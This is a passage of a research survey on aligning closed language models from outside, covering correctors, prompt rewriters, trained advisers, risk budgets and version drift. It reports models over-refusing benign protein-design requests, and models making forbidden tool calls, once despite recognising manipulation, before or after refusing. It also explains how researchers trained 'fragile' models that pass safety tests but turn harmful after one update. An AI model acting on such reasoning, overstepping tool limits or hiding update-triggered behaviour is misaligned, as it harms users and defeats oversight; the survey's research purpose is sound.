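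Users who can train the target model can avoid the delay of running a corrector on every answer by using the corrector only to produce training data. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca 7B on Aligner's corrected answers, which raised its helpfulness by 14.0% and its harmlessness by 63.7%. DPO on the same data, with each corrected answer preferred to the original, made the model almost as harmless but lowered its helpfulness by 51.3%, because its answers became cautious and had little content.

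With open weights, the corrector can also share the target's computation. A separate corrector has to process the whole conversation before it writes its first word, even though the target has just done the same. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) turns the corrector into a set of adapters on the target model. The adapters take effect only after a special sequence of text, so they can reuse what the target has already computed for everything before it. One adapter classifies each answer as harmless or as one of six kinds of harm, and only harmful answers go on to a second adapter, which corrects that kind of harm. Earlier work on such adapters measured speedups of up to 30 times for short outputs. Users of a closed model can replicate the classification step with a small classifier, but they can't reuse the target's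 computation.

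## Changing the prompt or adding advice

A second model can also reword the user's request or add advice to it before the target model answers. This needs only text access to the target, and unlike correcting an answer afterwards, it lets the user read the answer as it is generated. However, the target may ignore or misread the new wording, and nothing checks the answer before the user sees it.

If a rewriter $F$ turns the request $x$ into $F(x)$, its aim is to maximize

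$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid F(x))}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The target model receives the rewritten prompt, but the reward depends on how well its answer addresses the original prompt. Otherwise, the rewriter could score well by replacing hard questions with easy ones.

### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used preference data to learn how to reword prompts in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*. They took about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from four public collections that included HH-RLHF and conversations from Chatbot Arena. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote each prompt to make an answer like the preferred one more likely. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to produce the new prompt from the original alone. The resulting rewriter, BPO, runs once per prompt and doesn't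 depend on which model will answer.

BPO typically rewrites a prompt to ask for an explanation, fill in missing detail, list points to cover, or steer an unsafe request towards harmless advice. For example, one test prompt was about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. After three passes, BPO had turned it into a request for a detailed analysis of the war's length, its casualties and the Holocaust.

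The table shows wins minus losses against the same model with the original prompts, in percentage points, averaged over four test sets.

| Target | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude 2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| text-bison (Google) | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.8 | 6.7 |
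| Vicuna 13B | 13.1 | 12.8 |

The paper's abstract describes the first two results as win rate increases of 22% and 10%. If ties count as half a win, the win rates are 61% and 55%, equivalent to gains of 78 and 35 Elo points. GPT-4's gain comes mostly from one test set, Dolly Eval, where the reworded prompts won 51% of comparisons and lost 23%. On the other three sets, the average lead was 4 percentage points, which is within sampling error.

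One rewriter improved models from several developers, and judges from two companies agreed on the direction every time. That is fairly good evidence of transfer, but the size of the gains is doubtful because Cheng and colleagues did not control for length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for detail, it gained 29 points on the scale of this table, more than any model gained from BPO. Controlling for length removed nearly all of that gain. The two tests used different prompts and judge instructions, so the comparison is rough. But BPO often asks for detail too, and Cheng and colleagues could easily have included a fixed sentence asking for detail as a baseline.

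The preference data seem to matter. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the prompts without having seen any preferred and rejected answers, its own gain fell from 22.0 points to 4.6. On the Self-Instruct Eval test set, these rewrites lost to the original prompts by 56% to 37%.

#### Comparison with PPO and DPO

Cheng and colleagues also trained two Vicuna models with PPO and DPO and compared the results with BPO on the original models, using GPT-4 as the judge.

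| Comparison (wins minus losses) | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPO against PPO | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | 12.8 | 11.2 |

The second row is a draw, although the abstract reports that BPO can outperform both methods. The PPO models were also weak baselines, since they beat the original Vicuna models by only 7.0 and 8.7 points. The last row is more useful because it suggests that better prompts could also help users of aligned closed models. A model already trained with DPO still gained from them, although longer answers could again explain part of the gain.

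Given a passage to summarize, BPO tends to rewrite the passage along with the instruction. It did not learn how to improve mathematics prompts, and it sometimes makes a general question too specific. A careful user would send such requests to the target model unchanged.

Developers who can train a model may not need to run BPO on every request. Cheng and colleagues reworded the instructions in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 training examples, and had an OpenAI model answer them again. A 7B Llama model trained on 1,000 of the new examples beat one trained on all 52,000 originals by 22 points.

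### P-Aligner

BPO's rewriter imitates ChatGPT's suggestions, but nobody tested whether each suggestion led to a better answer. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) added that test in *P-Aligner*. They had GPT-4 change 10,000 requests one step at a time, following one of ten principles, such as adding background, improving the tone or asking the model to verify its solution. Llama 3.1 8B wrote three answers to each version, and a reward model scored them against the original request. Each version's score was the average of these three scores.

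Trying every sequence of changes would take too long, so the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search. Each version of the request is a node in a tree, and each further change to it creates a child. A node's value $Q$ is the average of its own score and its children's values. To decide which child $N'$ of a node $N$ to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest

$$Q(N') + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\log V(N)}{V(N')}},$$

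where $V$ counts visits. Suppose one child has a value of 0.12 and one visit, another has 0.16 and three visits, and their parent has four. The formula gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the search returns to the first child, which looks slightly worse but has had less attention.

After at most 20 steps, the best and worst versions in the tree become a preference pair. Song and colleagues then ran DPO on a 3B Llama model with these pairs to teach it to write a good version directly. The training changes only the rewriter, not the target. Once trained, P-Aligner takes about 0.1 seconds per request, while running the search with GPT-4 takes 5.3 seconds.

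The next table shows the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o's answers, averaged over the same four test sets that Cheng and colleagues used. Ties don't count as wins.

| Target | Original prompt | BPO | P-Aligner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 22.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2, after SimPO | 62.0 | 67.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 4.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with best-of-N | 2.0 | 6.4 | 31.6 |

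P-Aligner leads BPO by 35 points on GPT-4 Turbo here. The abstract gives 28.35, probably because that figure is an average that includes Arena-Hard, where the prompts are already detailed and gains were smaller.

P-Aligner learned which prompts work well for Llama 3.1 8B, so its gains on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma show that it transfers between model families. But the size of those gains is hard to believe. With the original prompts, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o in only 7.5% of comparisons, although the two models were close in general quality. The judge may have been rewarding the length or layout of responses, which rewording a prompt can easily change.

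Song and colleagues' examples support this suspicion. When asked who Aerosmith's lead singer was, Gemma gave the name in one sentence. After P-Aligner rewrote the question as a polite request for information about the vocalist of a "renowned American rock band", Gemma added a paragraph about Steven Tyler's voice and stage presence. BPO left the question unchanged. In another example, a short answer about fighting recessions became a list of ten policies. Many people would prefer the list, but probably not the paragraph about Tyler.

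### One fixed prompt or a rewrite for each request

BPO and P-Aligner write a new prompt for every request. A developer whose requests are all similar can instead search for one good instruction and put it before each request. After the search, using the instruction requires no second model and adds almost no delay.

In principle, a separate prompt for each request can't do worse, because

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p J(p,x)\big] \;\geq\; \max_p\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(p,x)\big],$$

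where $J(p,x)$ is the average reward for request $x$ with prompt $p$. Suppose half of the requests call for a brief answer and half for a thorough one, and the right style earns 1 and the wrong style 0.2. Always asking for brevity earns 0.6 on average, whereas choosing the style correctly each time earns 1. The rewriter has to recognize which kind of request it has, however, and one that guesses at random also earns 0.6. A fixed prompt can also contain rules for different cases, which narrows the gap if the target applies them properly.

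GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) is a leading method for finding a fixed prompt. A language model reads records of the target model's attempts at training examples, identifies what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. GEPA keeps each candidate prompt unless another beats it on every example, so a prompt that does well only on unusual cases can still contribute to later prompts.

Singhal and colleagues tested GEPA on nine reasoning tasks, with a separate fixed prompt for each task. It raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 71.3% to 87.0%. However, an existing prompt with three worked examples reached 82.9%, so most of the gain did not require a search.

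A fixed prompt can also fit its training examples too closely. When Cheng and colleagues used OPRO, an earlier search method, to find prompts for eight kinds of everyday request, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got worse on more than half of them. One of the prompts OPRO selected for summarization was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which makes no sense for most passages.

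#### PrefPO

PrefPO, Singhal and colleagues' own method, can produce either kind of prompt. It starts with two prompts and repeats these steps 15 times:

1. The target answers with each of two prompts from the pool.
2. A judge model compares the answers against written criteria, without being shown the prompts, and explains its choice.
3. Another model call uses the explanation to improve the losing prompt.
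4. The improved prompt joins the pool.

PrefPO averaged 87.5% across the nine reasoning tasks with one fixed prompt per task, nearly the same as GEPA. The researchers also optimized prompts separately for each of 148 difficult formatting requests. Before optimization, GPT-4o met all of a request's requirements on 39.9% of single attempts. It succeeded on all 20 attempts for 82.4% of the requests with PrefPO's prompts and 84.5% with TextGrad's. The results for the optimized prompts are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each final prompt by its success over 20 attempts, the same measure they report.

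The next table gives the formatting results with different models running the search.

| Model comparing the answers | Model improving the prompts | Requests passing all 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 79.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 72.3% |
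| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68.2% |

Models from several developers can therefore run the search, although GPT-4o wrote the answers in every row. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a strong model matters more for improving prompts than for comparing answers. Their evidence is the difference between 79.7% and 74.3%, which is only eight requests.

PrefPO doesn't need labelled examples, but it needs a judge that can tell which answers are better. On the formatting requests, where the criteria are explicit, the judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it did so only 42% to 54% of the time without the correct answers, and changes made the prompt worse on average. With 50 labelled examples, its accuracy on this task was 90%. For general preferences, such as tone or helpfulness, there are no correct answers to give the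 judge.

Optimization also tends to make prompts longer. On the formatting requests, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the original length and PrefPO's 4.7 times. Some of the additions help pass the test more than they help the user. In one case, TextGrad changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", presumably to leave a safety margin.

#### Prompts for best-of-N

The best prompt for a single answer may not be the best for best-of-N. Suppose one prompt always produces an answer worth 0.6, while another produces one worth 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The first is better on average, 0.6 against 0.55. But if the user draws four answers and correctly identifies the best, the second prompt averages about 0.86, while the first still gives 0.6.

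*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) finds that choosing the prompt separately from the sampling method can lead to substantial misalignment. It instead optimizes the prompt for the sampling method the user will apply, and discards weak candidates along the way to keep the search within a fixed budget.

### Advisor Models

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add advice to the user's request without changing it. A small open model, the adviser, reads the request and writes the advice. The closed model reads both and answers. They train the adviser by reinforcement learning, using the reward for that answer.

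Training works without any access to the closed model's weights or probabilities. If $\pi_\phi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the adviser writes advice $a$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid x)\big].$$

The closed model affects this only through its answer $y$, which the user can read. The gradient itself passes through the adviser alone.

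Asawa and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several pieces of advice for the same request. Suppose the adviser writes eight pieces of advice about a tax return, and three of them lead to a correct answer. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.375, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the three successful pieces get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The update makes the successful advice more likely and the rest less likely.

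Every piece of advice requires at least one call to the closed model. Training on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice each time, takes 32,000 calls, which the researchers estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a top model. So they trained the adviser with cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, then tried it on stronger ones.

#### Learning hidden preferences

In three experiments, the adviser had to discover preferences that the request did not state. In one, five named users each wanted film and book reviews of a particular length, between 10 and 1,000 words. In another, they each wanted reviews at a particular reading level. In the third, students differed in whether they liked worked solutions that asked them questions or showed more than one method.

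For review length, the reward was

$$\frac{1}{1 + |L - P|/P},$$

where $L$ is the actual length and $P$ the preferred one. This is quite lenient, since a review of half the preferred length still earns 0.67.

A 7B Qwen adviser learned all three almost perfectly with GPT-4o mini as the target. It scored 0.94 out of 1 for length and 0.95 for the worked solutions, and got the reading level right 99.6% of the time. Before training, it told GPT-4o mini that a user named Matei liked detailed reviews of 500 to 600 words, but Matei wanted ten words. After training, it asked for eight to ten words and supplied an example.

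GEPA barely improved on the unoptimized model in any of the three experiments, although it could see the reward the same number of times and its developers helped check the setup. Fixed prompts themselves seem to be part of the problem, since even a prompt that listed every user's true preferences did worse than the adviser. With 100 users, that prompt scored 0.63 for review length, compared with 0.62 for no help and 0.85 for the adviser.

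A stronger model might use a long list better than GPT-4o mini did. A simple program could also look up the user's name and insert only that person's preference, but the paper doesn't include this baseline. The adviser's main advantage is that it learns the preferences from rewards alone. But it has to learn them during training, so it has no information about a new user.

The advisers also worked on GPT-5, which was not used in their training, raising its rewards from between 40% and 60% of the maximum to at least 85%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the review-length adviser raised the reward from 0.43 to 0.84. This is good evidence that advisers transfer between model families, but only for preferences that are easy to put into words. Any capable model can follow an instruction to write 1,000 words, but a taste for a certain kind of humour would be harder to convey.

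#### Specialized tasks

Asawa and colleagues also trained advisers for tasks with measurable results. One task is translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The translation score in the table measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. For software problems, fewer steps are better.

| Task | Trained with | Without and with advice | Transferred to | Without and with advice |
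| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax returns, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8%, 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2%, 85.6% |
| Translation, score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1, 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2, 47.8 |
| Translation, score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1, 45.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2, 45.1 |
| Software problems, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1, 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7, 26.3 |
| Software problems, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1, 14.4 | GPT-5 | 8.1, 7.1 |

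The tax result, which looks the most impressive, comes from a test of only 25 examples, all from the easiest level of the benchmark. The gain of 18.4 points amounts to fewer than five tax returns. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.2 gained more than the model the adviser had trained with, which may be partly luck.

The advice cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps from 19.1 to 14.4 (24.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro's from 31.7 to 26.3 (17%), though the abstract gives the 24.6% figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of problems solved did not fall for either model. All the problems came from one Python library, so the adviser may have learned where to look in that library more than how to work efficiently in general.

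GPT-5 gained little in translation because it was already close to the human score of 51.6. An adviser trained with a weak model can supply knowledge that a stronger model already has. The lack of benefit is clearer in mathematics, where training an adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues suggest that there was nothing useful for the adviser to learn.

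An experiment on the translation task compared advice with ordinary training, using an open target, Qwen2.5 7B. The model scored 31.2 at the start, 39.0 with a trained 3B adviser and 42.4 after direct reinforcement learning, so advice achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training stopped, so the final proportion could be different.

#### Harm from untrained advice

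Without this training, a small model's advice may well make a stronger target model less accurate. On tax returns, where GPT-4.1 mini revised its first attempt after receiving the adviser's comments, an untrained adviser lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. GEPA's prompt raised it only to 58.4%. On the software problems, an untrained adviser cut the number of steps to 13.7, fewer than with the trained one, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%.

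Advice on the wrong subject seems to do less damage. An adviser trained on review length did not reduce GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500, and similar tests on a newer model also showed no loss. Strong target models rarely requested advice when given the option.

OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o mini in January 2027, but the results on GPT-5 and Claude suggest that much of what an adviser learned with it would still be useful. A user would have to test the adviser on each new model, since the gain in translation shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6 on GPT-5.

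### Advisers trained on an agent's failures

Reinforcement learning is expensive when the target is an agent that takes minutes to complete each task. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, published in October, trains the adviser on written examples of good advice instead. The method has five stages:

1. A strong model studies the agent's failures on training questions and groups them into a fixed list of strategies and short directives.
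2. The agent attempts every training question with each strategy, and a grader records which one worked best.
3. A teacher model, which can see the grades and the agent's attempts, selects the advice that would have helped.
4. A small adviser learns to select the same advice from the question alone.
5. When the agent is in use, a program turns the adviser's selections into text and adds the text to the agent's prompt.

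The teacher knows the answers and could leak them into its advice. Koyluoglu prevents this by letting it choose only from general directives, such as covering every company named in the question. If no strategy beats leaving the agent alone, the correct label is to recommend none. This should avoid some of the harm that untrained advice did in Asawa and colleagues' tests.

The main test used a financial research agent from the company Samaya. With an 8B adviser, the agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria on 220 questions, up from 52.9% without it. The cost per question rose from $0.93 to $1.14. Samaya's high-effort version scored 56.0% and cost $1.81, so the advice gave about the same quality for 37% less. Each figure comes from one run, and the 0.6-point difference between the advised and high-effort versions could easily be chance. Koyluoglu also works at Samaya and is a co-author of the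 benchmark, so an outside replication would be valuable.

Three further tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the agent.

| Task | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping, score | 54.6 | 63.4 |
| Database queries, accuracy | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Long expert documents, share of checklist covered | 49.7% | 54.5% |

Much of the shopping gain came from copying details out of the request. If a user wanted trousers in size xx-large, the adviser told the agent to click the "xx-large" button. The share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%, but a simple text-matching rule that supplied only these details would have reached 19.4%. For database queries, the most useful advice would have named the right tables and columns, but the adviser couldn't see the database. It achieved only about 27% of the gain possible from using the best strategy for each question.

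The kind of advice that helped depended on the agent. For the strong financial agent, the whole gain disappeared when Koyluoglu removed general directives from the teacher's advice. For the small shopping agent, a general reminder to check all the options had no effect, but naming the exact button added almost 9 points. A small model probably needs the decision made for it because, unlike a strong model, it can't work out when a general rule applies.

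This could be a problem for developers who train an adviser with a cheap model and use it on an expensive one, because the adviser may learn to give instructions the stronger model doesn't need. Koyluoglu expects advice about the question, such as which sources to consult, to carry over to other agents better than advice about one agent's habits, but has not yet tested either kind.

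## What outside adjustment cannot guarantee

Adding a corrector or an adviser to a closed model aligns the system as a whole but doesn't change the model's own tendencies. Suppose the model gives an unacceptable answer to 5% of requests, and a corrector repairs 90% of those answers. If every request passes through the corrector, 0.5% of final answers are unacceptable. If 10% of requests bypass it, perhaps because a new application calls the model directly, the rate almost doubles to 0.95%.

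Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured this difference between system and model. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated workplace tools and asked them to do things that the rules of the job forbade. In some runs, a program outside the model blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. This cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the program as without it, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation in its written reasoning, but proceeded on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The program blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

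Training the weights would carry the new behavior into every application that uses the model. But the change isn't permanent either, since anyone with the weights can alter them again.

### Models that pass every test until an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that testing a model's outputs can't show how it will behave after its next update. They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs of input and output. A model is aligned if it produces none of them:

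$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O}$$

It is robustly aligned for a training set $\mathcal{V}$ if this remains true after one gradient step on that set, whatever the step size α:

$$\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V})$$

Their first theorem shows that an aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and that no test using only outputs can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. The theorem holds for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, under mild conditions.

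The proof works because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network ends by multiplying a vector $x$ by two matrices, giving $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels. But it changes the gradients, and so the effect of training.

A model with two weights, $f(x) = vwx$, shows how large the effect can be. It returns its input both when $v = w = 1$ and when $v = 20$ and $w = 0.05$. Suppose we train both versions for one step on the input 1 with a target of 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, so the output for 1 becomes 0.98. In the second, $v$ barely changes but $w$ drops to −0.15, so the output becomes −3.

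With more hidden units, an adversary can choose $A$ so that the update makes the model produce a particular forbidden output. Before the update, the fragile model answers every question exactly as a robust one does, so no one can tell them apart by asking questions. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs a model can hide can grow linearly with its number of hidden parameters.

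Bakman and colleagues also trained fragile versions of two real models. The loss rewarded safe answers with the current weights and harmful answers after a simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful AdvBench requests before and after one real training step on various harmless data.

| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
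| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so a customer relying on this test would have chosen the fragile one. The method also worked for honesty and privacy. One update cut a fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%, and another fragile Llama went from revealing none of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten to revealing all of them.

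Someone who sees only a model's outputs can't assume that a good test result for one version will hold for the next. The same is true of hosted tuning, which also updates the weights. Testing again after the update helps, because the harmful behavior is then visible in the answers.

The ordinary models changed little under the same updates, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary updates usually destroy alignment. The fragile models existed only because researchers had trained them to fail, and even in those, a step on mathematics problems mostly didn't trigger the change. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, but they cite earlier work in which overfitting a model with no planted weakness to just ten harmless examples broke its refusals.

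Unlike the theorem's models, the fragile language models also did not produce exactly the same outputs as the ordinary ones. A broader test might have exposed the fragile models, although a developer who knew the questions could have trained them to pass.

### A budget for risk

If the target can't be trusted to stay safe, a user can try to limit the risk of each answer from outside. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, offer a method for choosing between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but riskier ones. The system has several candidate answers and a fallback, such as a refusal. Each candidate $i$ gets two numbers, its gain in helpfulness over the fallback, $M_i$, and its extra risk, $\Delta_i$. A linear program then finds the probability $\pi_i$ of returning each answer:

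$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \leq T$$

$T$ is the risk budget. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule from a game in which the system must commit to a choice without knowing whether the user means well.

Suppose the only candidate has a helpfulness gain of 3 and an extra risk of 4, and the budget is 1. The program returns the candidate 25% of the time and the fallback 75% of the time.

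The method guarantees that if every risk score is within ε of the truth, keeping the estimated average risk below $T - 2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average below $T$. The margin is 2ε because the scores of both the candidate and the fallback may be wrong. With ε = 0.2, the system in the example would return the candidate only 15% of the time.

The guarantee covers only average risk, so a user can still receive a risky answer. The average is also misleading. In most of the experiments, the risk score is the logarithm of the probability that the target model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is potentially harmful. An even mixture of answers with probabilities of 1% and 81% therefore has the same average score as a single answer at 9%, although the mixture's average probability is 41%.

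The user also needs a value of ε that holds for every candidate. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, the self-assigned scores agreed with human labels only 70.5% of the time, so a small ε would be hard to justify. The experiments on the other three benchmarks used a softer penalty that the theorem doesn't cover.

The next table compares Safety Game with the best of six other selection rules for each model. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice safety questions.

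| Model | SafetyBench accuracy, best other rule | SafetyBench accuracy, Safety Game | SORRY-Bench unsafe answers, best other rule | SORRY-Bench unsafe answers, Safety Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 54.8 | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 54.4 | 29.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 56.1 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.6 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 57.4 | 60.1 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

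Across four benchmarks, Safety Game was best or tied for best in 14 of 20 cases. It failed badly with the smallest model, whose judgments of its own answers were poor. On gpt-oss, the rules that gave almost no unsafe answers mostly selected blunt refusals, while Safety Game's refusals were more informative.

The other rules rank answers by likelihood or correctness, so a safety filter is a fairer comparison. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh gave Safety Game and the filters the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier. They report that Safety Game chose a safe answer for 419 of the 440 requests and the best filter did so for 338, but their detailed results give 392 for the strictest filter. That filter also had a lower average probability of returning an unsafe answer than Safety Game (10.9% against 15.5%). The evidence that Safety Game beats a well-chosen filter is therefore mixed.

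All five models have open weights. Self-scoring needs the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which many closed models don't provide, but a separate classifier can score the text without them. Like best-of-N, the method can return a good answer only if one is among the candidates.

### When the provider changes the target

A prompt or corrector can also stop working because the target model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can alter a model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure while customers' programs keep calling the same address.

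In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 protein-design requests to three versions of Claude Opus, five times each, with the same system prompt. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign requests, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every request in the highest-risk group, so Opus 4.7's stricter behavior brought no improvement there.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of such changes, the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions:

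$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. Based on the majority result for each request, the measure is 0 between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It is 16% between 4.6 and 4.7, because 23 requests changed from answers to refusals and none changed the other way. The measure does not detect changes in the content of answers, so users also need to score that content.

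Rewording the system prompt would probably not have undone the change. In a smaller test, four alternative system prompts moved the refusal rates of Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by at most 6.7 points. Weidener and colleagues can't tell whether the model or a separate filter at Anthropic produced the refusals, and if it was a filter, a better prompt might have no effect.

Customers can at least choose when to adopt a named version, until the provider retires the old one. Silent changes are harder to prove. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o as an evaluator in May and June 2026, with the same dated version and procedure. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper infers a silent update, but exact zeros could also come from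 a fault in the test.

Switching models can break a prompt in small, repairable ways. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search application whose prompts passed all tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely but inferred less, so it missed steps that the old prompts had left unstated. Stating those steps restored the score to 100%.

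Some prompts still work after a change of provider. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt optimized for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku worked well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and attempts to adapt it brought no clear improvement.

The direction of change is also hard to predict. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, whereas Opus 4.7 refused more often. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found refusal behavior more stable within model families than between them, so a jump like Opus 4.7's may be unusual. Users also cannot easily limit testing to the requests most at risk, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to identify them.

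### Actions that take effect before the answer

A corrector can repair an answer before the user reads it. But an agent may already have sent a message or deleted a file by the time it writes its answer, and editing the answer won't undo the action.

Even a model that refuses in its final answer may already have taken a forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira found that, under a system prompt that stressed safety, models made a forbidden tool call but refused in their final answer in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal. Some of these calls may have been attempts to gather information before deciding, but with real tools the model would already have read the data.

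The safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. So changing the prompt can reduce harmful actions considerably, but it leaves far too many for high-risk work.

Other studies also found that good behavior in text is weak evidence of good behavior with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts and found that models behaved differently with tools on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in text. The training carried over to tool use in some models, but two others stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. Refusals may also not last through a long task. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 later completed 8% of the unsafe tasks it had first refused, and Mistral Large 3 completed 60%.

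The software around a model also affects its safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some agent systems made a model safer and others made the same model less safe. Users therefore need to test the complete agent, including its tools.

For agents, an outside component fits naturally between the model's decision and the action. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a second model to judge each proposed computer action, block unsafe ones and return an explanation so that the agent can try again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) applies a similar design to tool calls and alerts a person if the agent keeps failing the check. Neither requires retraining the agent. But checking one call at a time can miss a harmful plan made of individually harmless steps, and Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack of this kind that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

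### Inspecting and replacing the added parts

One argument for outside adjustment is that its parts are easier to inspect, test and replace than a closed model's weights. The evidence for this is good when the parts are explicit rules. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 779 automated tests on their rules, which classified every case correctly. *OSGuard*'s checker uses the same interface for stored examples and live tasks, so developers can measure its mistakes before giving it control.

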